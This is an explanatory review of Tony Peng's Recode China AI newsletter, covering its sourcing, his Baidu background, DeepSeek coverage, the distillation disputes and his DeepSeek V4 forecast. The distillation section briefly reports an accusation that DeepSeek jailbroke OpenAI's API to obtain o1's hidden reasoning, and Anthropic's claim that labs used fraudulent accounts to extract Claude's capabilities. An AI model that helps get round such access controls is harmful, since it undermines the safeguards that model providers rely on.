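# Recode China AI: Tony Peng's Newsletter on Chinese AI

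## Who writes Recode China AI, how it works and who reads it

Recode China AI is an English-language newsletter that covers China's AI companies, their models and the government policy around them. Tony Peng writes it and publishes it on Substack, a platform that emails posts to subscribers. Reletter's directory entry, *Recode China AI*, quotes Peng's tagline, "Your weekly guide to China's AI breakthroughs, trends, and stories", and lists the pricing as freemium, meaning that anyone can subscribe for free and a paid tier is also available. Peng had published 187 issues by spring 2026.

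In his author's note, Peng describes himself as "ex-Baidu Global Head of Comms and a former AI reporter". He reported on AI before joining Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine and develops the ERNIE family of language models.

The note gives no dates and doesn't name the outlet where Peng reported. The newsletter's start date is also unconfirmed. 2022 is a guess at best, based on the issue count: 187 weekly issues would take a little over three and a half years, which points to a start that summer. But Peng doesn't publish strictly every week. His list of posts for the first half of 2025 has three in eight days in January, then none between 7 April and 3 June. The missing dates matter because, without them, a reader cannot rule out that Peng wrote the early issues while he was still a Baidu spokesman.

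### Essays and digests

Recode China AI publishes two kinds of post. Some are essays in which Peng explains a single event or model and gives his opinion, sometimes under the heading "My Two Cents". Others round up the week's news, and by autumn 2026 Peng was no longer drafting most of that text himself. The September digest, *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026), opens with a note that an AI agent "mostly compiled and drafted" it and that Peng then checked the facts and edited it.

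The agent works from the feed of China AI Index, a news aggregator. In the week to 12 September 2026, the feed held 297 stories: 204 in Chinese, 89 in English and four editors' picks. A reader without Chinese would have missed about two thirds of that coverage, which is a fair argument for the newsletter. The digest opens with three lead stories, then gives short items under headings such as models, funding and policy, each followed by links to the original reports. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) has the same format and covers a quiet holiday week in October, when the feed held 132 stories.

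Peng is open about the arrangement, and the links make each item easy to check, but it is hard to tell which judgements are his. The October digest sensibly cautions that the advertised improvements in a new video model, Vidu Q4 Preview, still need hands-on testing, but readers can't tell from the text whether that caution came from Peng or the agent. Anyone who wants Peng's own judgement is better off with the essays.

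### Where the material comes from

Peng draws on Chinese technology media, technical papers, posts on X, translated interviews and, occasionally, a source he does not name. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) uses several of these to cover the resignation of Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models. Peng takes the date of the resignation letter from LatePost, a Chinese outlet he calls one of the country's most reliable on technology, and the announcement from Lin's own post on X. He cites "my source" on whether Lin had actually left yet, without saying who that is or how the person would know, so readers have to trust him on this point, though they can look up the other two sources.

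In Recode China AI's *DeepSeek's Next Move* (2026), Peng uses technical papers by researchers at the laboratory DeepSeek to try to work out what it would put into its next model. One of the papers, from January 2026, describes a memory system called Engram. Peng explains it with the phrase "New York City". An ordinary language model has to work out every time that the three words name one place, whereas a model with Engram can look the phrase up in a stored table. I think most readers would find explanations like this the most useful part of Peng's writing, because few people outside the field would get through the paper.

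The same essay also relies on Western reporting from Reuters, The Information and the Financial Times for the new model's purpose and abilities. Peng's own contribution is to compare those reports with the papers and the public code. The digests often link directly to company announcements on X, such as Tencent's September 2026 post releasing a speech model called AuK. Such posts are publicity, but the links at least show readers where the claims came from. Peng less often publishes translations, such as his January 2025 English version of a 2023 interview with DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng.

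Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes ChinAI, an older newsletter based on translation. Ding is betting that the people who know most about Chinese AI are Chinese people writing in Chinese, so he translates their articles, along with documents from government departments and think tanks. He calls the results "(sometimes) weekly translations". In *ChinAI #365*, he names the outlet behind a piece on automated web traffic, says it is a technology platform based in Tianjin, and reminds readers which of its articles he has translated before. Every subscriber gets the same content, and those who can afford to pay do so voluntarily. Ding chooses the pieces and comments on them, but the main argument is a Chinese author's, whereas Peng makes the argument himself. Peng's approach is quicker to read and often more technical, but it leaves readers more dependent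 on his selection.

### Terms that recur in the newsletter

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its data and code are public. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Peng usually calls these models "open source." A closed model is available only through its maker's app or paid programming interface, so the maker can charge for each use and customers never get a copy of the model.

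A mixture of experts (MoE) design splits a network into many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). A small router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the highest scorers and combines their outputs. Recode China AI describes DeepSeek's first MoE design as having 64 specialised experts, six of which the router picked for each token, and two shared experts.

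Baidu's latest release, ERNIE 5.5, has 280 billion parameters but uses only 14 billion of them, or 5%, for any one token, according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). The computation per token depends mostly on these active parameters, but memory depends on the total, because the next token may need a different set of experts. Baidu offers an 8-bit version, which takes one byte per parameter, so the weights alone fill about 280 gigabytes. Anyone may download the model, but running it at a useful speed takes a server.

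Export controls are US rules that limit which advanced chips and chipmaking tools companies can sell to China. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China, traces the controls to American worry about Chinese AI, especially its military use, and says they aim to hinder China's progress. The controls are the background to much of Peng's technical writing. He explains DeepSeek's preference for designs like mixture of experts as a way to get more out of limited computing power, memory bandwidth and chips.

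### The Baidu question

Peng's years in communications show in what he notices. In his essay on Lin's resignation, he mentions a panel two months earlier at which Lin had put China's chance of winning the AI race below 20%. Peng doubts that the remark caused the exit, but he adds that people inside a company notice such statements and that the resulting publicity pressure makes life harder for everyone involved. He also describes an Alibaba staff meeting, held after the news broke, as essentially damage control. A reporter who had never had to deal with an executive's stray comment might have left the panel out. Still, Peng's reading is informed opinion about how companies behave, not evidence of what happened inside Alibaba.

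Peng's past job at Baidu also creates an obvious conflict of interest. He writes about Baidu's direct competitors, and he could unintentionally go easy on former colleagues or hard on their rivals. In his author's note, he discloses the job but doesn't say whether he kept any financial tie to Baidu, such as shares.

The two essays from early March 2026 do not praise Baidu or even mention it. When Peng lists the Chinese laboratories competing with DeepSeek, he names Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance. He criticises Alibaba for failing to match ByteDance's chatbot Doubao despite heavy spending on promotion, but he also calls its Qwen models good and says that the team was not in trouble. He writes very favourably about DeepSeek, which is also a rival of Baidu, and argues that a closed model from a second-tier laboratory is worth nothing while DeepSeek gives its models away.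 That argument is awkward for Baidu, whose chief executive, Robin Li, had repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap", as ChinaTechNews reports.

The silence about Baidu could still be a kindness, since it spares the company an unflattering comparison. A more mundane explanation is that Baidu had dropped out of the leading group. Its management more or less conceded this in August 2026, since the word "return" in TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026) implies that ERNIE had left that tier. An analyst with no history at the company might well have drawn up the same list.

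The titles of earlier posts also suggest that Peng does not promote Baidu, his old employer, though titles are limited evidence. Of the twelve posts he published between 20 January and 17 June 2025, eight have DeepSeek in the title and one has Baidu. The Baidu title, from February, announces in neutral terms that Apple was working with Alibaba and Baidu on AI and that Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 was going open source. Both developments were good for Baidu, but they were also newsworthy. It is harder to tell whether Peng would criticise Baidu, and an essay comparing ERNIE with its rivals would be a better test of that.

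### Readership

Recode China AI's readership is not public. Reletter shows the newsletter's subscriber count only to paying customers, but its *ChinAI Newsletter* lists ChinAI as having "hundreds of paid subscribers" and as founded eight years ago.

The newsletter's public like counts are modest. The twelve posts from the first half of 2025 got between 5 and 30 likes each, with the most going to the Liang interview. Four posts from February and March 2026 got between 15 and 37, with the most going to an essay on public anxiety about AI in China. The two AI-drafted digests from that autumn got 7 and 6. Recent issues of ChinAI on Ding's list had between 16 and 68 likes in spring 2026, so the two newsletters are fairly close on this measure. Likes are a poor measure of audience size, however, because most people who read an email never press the button.

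There are few signs of the newsletter's influence beyond its subscriber list. Peng first wrote his essay on DeepSeek's next model for another newsletter, AI Supremacy, at the invitation of its author, Michael Spencer, and then updated it for his own readers. The other sign is that StratNews Global's *China* (2026), an article on AI anxiety, cites Peng for the point that people in China have mostly been optimistic about the technology. It describes him as a former AI reporter and close watcher of China's tech scene, but doesn't mention Baidu or the newsletter.

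## From weekly news digest to explaining DeepSeek, to mid-2025

In late 2024, Recode China AI was a weekly round-up of three news items. One issue covered Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ, an agent from the Beijing company Zhipu that operates a computer for its user, and an upcoming round of US chip restrictions. This format kept readers up to date but left too little room to explain complicated subjects, such as the chip rules Washington published that December. Those ran to more than 200 pages, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

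Peng dropped the digest format gradually. In January 2025 he was already writing posts on a single subject, but on 16 February he went back to a three-part headline. It covered the Apple and ERNIE news and a small model that beat a far larger one at mathematics. From 27 February to mid-June, every title on Peng's list has one subject. He also published less often after mid-February. A year later he was writing long essays such as *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026), which covers four new Chinese models and then discusses what they have in common.

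The likeliest reason for the change is DeepSeek, which gave foreign readers a Chinese AI company they had heard of and had questions about.

### R1 and Kimi k1.5

Zheng (2025) reported in *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1* that DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and that Moonshot AI, another Chinese start-up, released Kimi k1.5 a little over an hour later. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI had previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and very few others existed before R1.

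Peng compared the two Chinese models on 23 January in a post whose title presents them as closing the gap with o1. Four days later, technology shares fell sharply over DeepSeek, so his subscribers had the comparison before most people had heard of the company.

Kimi k1.5 got far less attention than R1, but the decision to treat the two together looks better now than it did then. Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed Washington in summer 2026. After its release, the German broadcaster DW reported that Donald Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models.

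### Liang Wenfeng's first interview

On 27 January, the day of the sell-off, Peng published his translation of an interview with Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. Liang had given only two media interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report. Peng translated the first, from May 2023, shortly after DeepSeek got its name. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* offers an annotated translation of the second, from 2024.

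Yu (2023) conducted that interview for *The Madness of High-Flyer*, and Cosmia Nebula has also translated it into English. In Nebula's translation, Liang says, "We're going to do AGI," meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI at a human level. He planned to start with language models and add vision later, and he didn't want to build applications or models for particular industries. He also wanted to test a conjecture that human thinking may essentially be a process of weaving language.

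Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, was funding DeepSeek. He had talked to venture capitalists, but they wanted to commercialise products and sell their stakes as soon as possible. When asked for a business case, he said there probably wasn't one, and he compared buying chips to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people who want to play.

High-Flyer had spent about 1 billion yuan on a computing cluster with roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips when, by Yu's account, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such processors. By late 2024, one analyst cited by CSET estimated that DeepSeek had some 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips. Readers who knew DeepSeek only as a tiny start-up that had embarrassed Silicon Valley would have found the discussion of chips the most useful part of the interview. DeepSeek's staffing was closer to the underdog story. Liang filled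 most core technical jobs with new graduates or people a year or two out of university, and he set no numerical performance targets.

The interview also helps explain why DeepSeek would give away a model as good as R1, which puzzled many people in January 2025. Liang had said twenty months earlier that he meant to share most of his training results so that even a small app could use large models cheaply. He was describing his own motives, and openness is also good publicity, but he said this well before DeepSeek had a famous model to promote.

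DeepSeek kept to parts of the plan. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* describes how Liang kept his team on research after early 2025 instead of building a mass-market product, and concludes that his high-minded aims eventually held the research back. But the company did not continue to rely on High-Flyer's money. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* covers a talk he gave to DeepSeek's investors in May 2026, and Peng's digest reported that October that the company was raising more than $12 billion.

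### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

Liang told Yu that copying an existing model is cheap and that research is expensive because it takes many more experiments. Within days of Peng's translation, American officials and companies were suggesting that DeepSeek had itself done some copying. Peng wrote about the controversy on 2 February, in a post that also introduced Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. According to its title and subtitle, the post discusses whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs, but they don't answer the question.

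In distillation, developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). In the original version, from 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" 95% and spread the remaining 5% over thousands of alternatives. The student trains on all these probabilities, which carry more information than the word "Paris" alone. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped build the open model Olmo 3, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that outsiders can't do this to a closed model, because its programming interface doesn't expose the information they would need.

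What people now call distillation is cruder:

1. A developer writes a large set of prompts and sends them to the stronger model.
2. The developer saves the answers and throws out the bad ones.
3. The developer trains a second model to predict the remaining answers, token by token.

How much the student learns depends on what the answers contain. Short final answers mostly pass on the teacher's style. Full worked solutions are more valuable because they also include the steps that led to the answer. A developer can also have the stronger model grade the student's attempts and use the grades in reinforcement learning.

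So OpenAI had good reason to hide o1's raw reasoning from users. According to Lambert, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of jailbreaking the API to get that reasoning anyway. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, adds that even the visible, step-by-step answers might have been enough to help train a rival.

The public evidence was thin. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation but did not describe it. When Nolan asked OpenAI for details, the company declined to give any, saying only that Chinese companies and others were constantly trying to distil American models.

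A company in OpenAI's position can check its logs to see which accounts sent suspicious prompts, but not what anyone did with the answers. DeepSeek knows what it trained on, but everyone else has only R1's public weights, which come without a list of the training texts. Outsiders can look for giveaways, such as a model that introduces itself as ChatGPT, but a model could have picked up that habit from the large amount of ChatGPT's writing on the web. As Nolan notes, OpenAI would struggle to prove exactly what DeepSeek had done without DeepSeek's internal data. The 2025 accusation was plausible, but nobody outside the two companies could confirm it.

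### The accusations of 2026

The dispute resurfaced in February 2026 with more detail. *AI Distillation Explained* lists three complaints made within eleven days. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek was "free-riding" on American models, Google described a campaign of 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "distillation attacks" on Claude.

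Peng's essay on DeepSeek's next model gave a few sentences to the accusations by OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that they "drew backlash from the AI community" because both companies and most of their peers are defendants in lawsuits over copyright and training data. The critics have a point, since it is awkward for companies to train on other people's writing without asking and then object when someone trains on theirs. But this hypocrisy doesn't show that the accused are innocent, and Peng leaves out most of OpenAI and Anthropic's case.

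Anthropic and the Chinese side both regard distillation as a normal method, but they disagree about permission to use it on another company's models. Anthropic, in a passage quoted by Interconnects, calls the method legitimate and says that laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects that competitors used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, against its terms and regional restrictions, to get capabilities for a fraction of the development cost. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and criticises Washington for treating it as theft.

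Peng also left Anthropic's figures out of his essay about DeepSeek, which is odd because they favour DeepSeek. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and just over 150,000 by DeepSeek, about 1% of the total.

Lambert thinks 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and he suspects that a small team ran them without much of the company knowing. But he estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough to noticeably improve a model in the later stages of training. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens.

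Even so, he doesn't consider distillation crucial to what the Chinese labs can do. Training on a teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Reinforcement learning, which now matters a great deal, requires a model to learn from its own attempts, so a lab has to generate those itself. He sees distillation mainly as a way for companies short of chips to rent someone else's computing power.

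Lambert is not neutral, since he builds open models and relies on synthetic data himself, but anyone in the field can check the technical argument about reinforcement learning. The data is weaker because Anthropic could count only the accounts it caught, and only on Claude, so DeepSeek's true total across all American models could be much higher. Based on public evidence, distillation probably helped MiniMax and Moonshot and explains little of DeepSeek's success.

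American officials did not make that distinction. According to AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves*, the White House science office issued a memo on "industrial-scale" distillation on 23 April 2026, and the State Department then sent every US embassy a cable naming all three companies. DW reported that by the summer Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was warning of sanctions.

### Thirty days of fame and the months after

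Peng kept writing about DeepSeek through February 2025. On the 9th he relayed the views of Allen Zhu Xiaohu, an outspoken venture capitalist, under a headline comparing DeepSeek to Android. On the 27th he looked back at the company's first month of fame and called it "China's ChatGPT Moment". In the subtitle, he credited DeepSeek with 100 million downloads and with forcing China's technology giants to rethink.

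The comparison with ChatGPT fits the sudden attention DeepSeek received but not what followed, because OpenAI turned ChatGPT into a huge consumer business and Liang didn't try to do the same with DeepSeek. In a more careful summary in his 2026 essay, Peng credits DeepSeek's V3 and R1 with upsetting three beliefs: that a leading model must cost hundreds of millions of dollars, that only Silicon Valley has the people to build one, and that chip shortages were widening China's gap with the United States.

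On 10 March, Peng asked whether Manus, an agent from the start-up Monica.im, was a "DeepSeek moment" for agents or "just a Claude wrapper", meaning a product built around Anthropic's model. The co-founder confirmed that Manus builds on existing models, according to Xataka On's *Move Over, DeepSeek*. Later that month Peng reported a warning from the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu that Chinese AI looks vibrant but is fundamentally chaotic, which suggests that the newsletter did not only promote Chinese AI. In June he wrote about ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

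In a 7 April headline, Peng presented a new training method from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University as coming "Ahead of DeepSeek-R2 Release". The method concerns reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and Peng wrote cautiously in the subtitle that it "may guide" R2. But R2 missed its reported release date in the first half of 2025, and Peng was still writing about it as a future model in March 2026.

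### Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE

R2's delay is relevant to the last post of this period, in which Peng explained on 17 June how Huawei had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on its own Ascend chips. In the subtitle, he wrote that the model had 718 billion parameters and was trained on "over 6,000" chips. Huawei's engineers report the same parameter count and round the number of chips to 6,000, so Peng had the basic facts right. He also called the model "DeepSeek-R1-Class" in the title, which is Huawei's own assessment of its performance.

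Huawei's engineers used 30% of the chips' theoretical computing rate for the calculations that training required. This is the most informative number, though Peng left it out of the title and subtitle. Much of the remaining capacity is typically lost to waiting. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them, and a chip with nothing to process sits idle. The engineers first simulated different model designs to find one that suited Ascend, then worked to reduce the delays between chips and the load on their memory. The 30% figure measures efficiency, so a slower chip at 30% still does less work in the same time than a faster one at 30%.

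The result shows that Huawei could train a very large model on Ascend with its own engineers doing the tuning. It is less clear whether other companies could do the same. In his 2026 essay in Recode China AI, Peng cites a Financial Times report that DeepSeek had tried to train R2 on Ascend chips and run into repeated failures. The newspaper attributed them to instability, slow connections between chips and immature software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for running finished models.

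There has been some progress since. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026) reports that a group including Huawei used at least 1,000 Ascend chips to post-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Post-training refines a model after its main training run and is a much smaller job than training from scratch. Chinese practitioners quoted in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* put Huawei's chips roughly two generations behind the international leaders, and the most advanced Chinese models are still trained largely on foreign chips.

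## Early 2026: comparing Chinese models and forecasting DeepSeek V4

At the start of 2026, DeepSeek was rumoured to be releasing V4, its next main model, before Chinese New Year on 17 February. Rival Chinese laboratories hurried to release their own models first so that V4 wouldn't overshadow them. V4 didn't appear, and Peng reviewed four of the rivals' models instead. In early March he wrote a forecast of V4. It is unusually easy to test, because DeepSeek published a long technical report with the model in April.

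### Four models compared

Recode China AI's comparison includes a short verdict on each model. The percentages below are calculated from the parameter counts in the post, which doesn't include any for M2.5.

| Model | Maker | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Peng's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Alibaba | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% | The most ambitious |
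| GLM-5 | Z.ai (Zhipu) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% | The best open-weight model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 1,040 billion | about 32 billion | 3.1% | Strong at visual coding and at search by agents |
| M2.5 | MiniMax | – | – | – | An office specialist and a smaller step forward |

GLM-5's first place has some outside support. On an index of benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, GLM-5 ranked first among open-weight models, followed by K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus.

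Most of the other numbers come from the companies themselves. Peng makes this clear for MiniMax, which said M2.5 completed 30% of all tasks in the company's daily operations and wrote 80% of its new code. He calls this either the most confident or the most audacious statement of the season. He is less careful elsewhere, stating as fact that Qwen3.5-Plus generates text up to 19 times as fast as Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-Max, and that K2.5 finishes jobs up to 4.5 times faster when it splits them among several agents.

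Alibaba also advertised Qwen3.5-Plus at about one eighteenth of the cost of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Peng attributes the claim to Alibaba and lists the prices, but he doesn't mention that the ratio depends on the mainland Chinese price of about $0.12 per million input tokens. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that many foreign developers use, the price was $0.40, roughly a fifth of Gemini's.

### Sparsity, multimodality and agents

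Peng finds three patterns in the four models. The first is sparsity, meaning that a model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. He writes that the new models push this further than any previous generation, which is only partly true. GLM-5 is about as sparse as DeepSeek's V3 design from December 2024, which used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%. K2.5 is sparser, but Moonshot built it on the existing Kimi K2.

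Peng's claim that laboratories had also begun to reduce the computation used for attention is better supported. Attention is the step in which a model compares each token with the text before it. GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, which limits the comparison to a selected part of that text. Peng puts Qwen3.5-Plus in the same group, but most of its reduction in computation comes from a different method. Instead of selecting earlier tokens, many of its layers keep a fixed-size memory and update it as they process the text.

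The second pattern is native multimodality, or training one model on text and images together from the start. Qwen3.5-Plus and K2.5 were their makers' first flagship models of this kind, and both could build a working website from a video of one. Peng concludes that open-weight models "are no longer text-only". But GLM-5, which he ranks highest, isn't among his examples, so a model could evidently still lead the field without native multimodality.

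The third pattern he noted is that the laboratories had rebuilt their training around agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model attempts a batch of tasks and the developers update it when the whole batch is done. Some agent tasks take a few steps and others take hundreds, so chips sit idle while the slowest tasks finish. Z.ai and MiniMax separated the attempts from the updates, so the model can be updated while long attempts are still running. But an older version of the model started those attempts, so Z.ai had to add corrections and filters for the outdated data.

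Peng says these models were credibly competing with the best closed systems on such work. Tests that DeepSeek ran on their successors two months later partly support his claim. On SWE-Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 scored 58.6% and 58.4%, slightly above the 57.7% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work, they scored 66.7% and 63.5%, below GPT-5.4's 75.1%.

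### Why DeepSeek kept making its models sparser

The forecast, published in Recode China AI the following month, builds on Peng's argument that DeepSeek uses sparsity to get around its hardware limits. The falling share of experts used for each token supports his argument. DeepSeek's first mixture-of-experts design used six of its 64 specialised experts for each token, or 9.4%. V2 used six of 160 (3.8%) and V3 used eight of 256 (3.1%). According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, uses six of 384 (1.6%).

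According to Peng, DeepSeek turned to attention after making the experts sparse, because the computation required for attention "exponentially grows" with the length of the text. The growth is actually quadratic, as DeepSeek's report confirms, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. With exponential growth, every additional token would multiply the total computation, and no computer could get through a long document. Peng had used the right word in the February comparison, so this was probably a slip, but it could mislead a newcomer.

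His account of the solution is better. In V3.2, a small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens using little compute, and the model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 most relevant. In a document of 100,000 tokens, that is about 2% of the text.

Peng also wrongly writes in the essay that DeepSeek-Math-V2 won the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Math-V2 is a model for mathematical proofs. He was probably thinking of its sibling V3.2-Speciale, for which DeepSeek announced gold-medal scores in both informatics and mathematics. Many contestants get gold-medal scores, so getting one is not the same as winning.

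### What Peng expected in V4

Peng expected V4 to combine sparse attention with two ideas from recent DeepSeek papers. One was manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which change how information passes between layers. In a standard network, each layer adds its output to a running signal that continues to the next layer. Researchers at ByteDance had proposed carrying several parallel copies of this signal and letting each layer mix them. This gives the model more flexibility, but the mixing can amplify the signal. If every layer made it 10% stronger, it would be more than 300 times as strong after V4-Pro's 61 layers.

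To fix this, DeepSeek restricts the table of numbers that controls the mixing. No number may be negative, and every row and column must add up to 1. The layers can then move the signal between copies but can't increase the total. Peng aptly compares this to a motorway where cars change lanes while the overall flow stays constant. His more formal description, that the method places the model's whole "parameter space" on a geometric surface, is too broad, because the constraint applies only to the mixing table, which in V4 has four rows and four columns per layer.

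The other idea was Engram, the stored table of familiar phrases. The model turns the last few tokens into an address and fetches the matching entry, which takes the same time however large the table is. Peng saw that this would suit DeepSeek because the table can sit in ordinary computer memory instead of the scarce memory on AI chips. In DeepSeek's tests, a table of 100 billion parameters slowed the model by less than 3%. But too large a table leaves the model too few parameters for reasoning.

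Peng also saw "no reason" why V4 would not use DualPath, a system for running models that DeepSeek had just published with two universities. When an agent returns to a long task, the machines that read the prompt have to load the data the model saved from the earlier text. Their connections to storage become overloaded, while the machines that write the answer have spare capacity. DualPath loads some of the data through the answer-writing machines, then transfers it to the prompt-reading ones. The researchers measured a near doubling in the amount of work the system could do.

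Peng based his forecast that V4 would be multimodal on a Financial Times report that it would generate pictures and video as well as text. He also cited DeepSeek's research on reading documents as images, which the team described as a step towards native multimodality. The research showed that DeepSeek was working towards this goal, but not when it would reach it.

### How the forecast did

| Subject | Peng's forecast in early March | V4 as released | Result |
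|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | That week | 24 April 2026, as a preview | Wrong by about seven weeks |
| Sparse attention | DeepSeek's existing method, taken further | The same method, applied to compressed text | Right |
| mHC | Included | Included | Right |
| Engram | Included | An idea for future models | Wrong |
| DualPath | Included in the system that runs V4 | Absent from the technical report | Unconfirmed |
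| Input types | Text, pictures and video, according to the press | Text, with multimodality still in development | Wrong |
| Chips | Early access for Huawei and Cambricon but not Nvidia or AMD, according to the press | One component tested on both Nvidia and Huawei chips; no training chips named | Unconfirmed |
| Performance | Among the best open-weight models, perhaps closer to the closed ones | Ahead of open rivals on many tests, behind the best closed models | Mostly right |

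The table covers only the April preview. DeepSeek released an updated Flash model in July and an updated Pro in August, as Willison (2026) notes in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. Peng's September digest led with another version, V4.1-Flash. It is unclear whether he ever assessed his forecast.

A one-word score understates the sparse attention result. In some layers, V4 merges every four tokens into one entry, then selects the relevant entries. When V4-Pro reads a million tokens, it selects 1,024 of 250,000 entries. Other layers merge every 128 tokens and use all the resulting entries. According to DeepSeek's report, V4-Pro at that length uses 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its memory for stored data from earlier tokens. Peng didn't predict the merging, but he had described an earlier DeepSeek design that combined compressed text with selected tokens.

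He also looked at clues in DeepSeek's public code, where developers had spotted an unknown "Model1". The code had switched from 576 dimensions to 512 in its attention calculations, and V4 does use 512. Peng took the code's references to Engram as a sign of "deep integration", but DeepSeek's V4 report mentions the Engram paper only as something to explore later.

On chips, Peng repeats the reports that DeepSeek had denied Nvidia early access to the model, yet he reads the Model1 code as tuned for Nvidia's newest processors. Both could be true, since DeepSeek can write software for Nvidia's chips without giving Nvidia the model, but Peng doesn't discuss this. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026) repeated the early-access story and traced it through Reuters to The Information. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*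 (Gordon, 2026) reported "full support" from Huawei's chips, but Nvidia also lists launch-day instructions for running V4 on its hardware. None of this shows which chips DeepSeek used for training, though ChinaTalk thinks they were probably still Nvidia's.

Peng's own cautious judgement of V4's performance proved more accurate than the leaks he passed on. Reuters and The Information had reported that V4 might beat Claude and ChatGPT at programming tasks involving long texts. In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Pro scored 83.5% at finding information in a million tokens, against 92.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It solved 67% of 30 programming tasks from DeepSeek's own engineers, while the older Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70%. Peng's forecast was generally better where he had read DeepSeek's papers than where he relied on press reports, with Engram as the main exception.

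### Were Chinese laboratories within three months?

In the subtitle of the February comparison, Peng wrote that Chinese laboratories "stay within three months of top U.S. models", but the essay contains no calculation. He seems to have matched GLM-5 with Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.5 with Gemini 3. Both American models came out in November 2025, so the gap would be three months if the Chinese models were as good. However, Peng writes only that one "targets" and the other "challenges" its American counterpart, and he mentions that Google had already moved on to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

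Two months later, DeepSeek's own assessment was less favorable. DeepSeek (2026) announced V4-Pro as rivalling the world's top closed models, but estimated in the technical report that it was about 3 to 6 months behind them. That estimate covers only reasoning tests, and ChinaTalk thought the gap felt larger.

Independent estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary with the tests used. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Another, undated Epoch AI estimate is three months. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private results deserve more weight because developers can train a model on public questions, sometimes unintentionally.

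Peng's figure was therefore at the optimistic end in February, but not absurd. "Three months on some public benchmarks" would have been safer.

### A second "DeepSeek moment"

Peng ended his forecast by writing that another "DeepSeek moment" like the one in early 2025 seemed "nearly impossible". He reasoned that DeepSeek's success had spurred on its Chinese rivals, so the field was now crowded and another good Chinese model would not be a surprise.

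He was right about V4, which did not cause the shock that R1 had. Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) judged that it "landed flat" and might not beat its best domestic rivals. Nvidia's shares had fallen 17% in a day after R1, but they rose more than 4% on the day of V4's release, as Weijin (2026) points out in *DeepSeek-V4: A Need for Reassessment*. Willison was more favorable, calling the model "almost on the frontier" for a fraction of the price. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) argued that V4 might matter politically even if it did not perform best.

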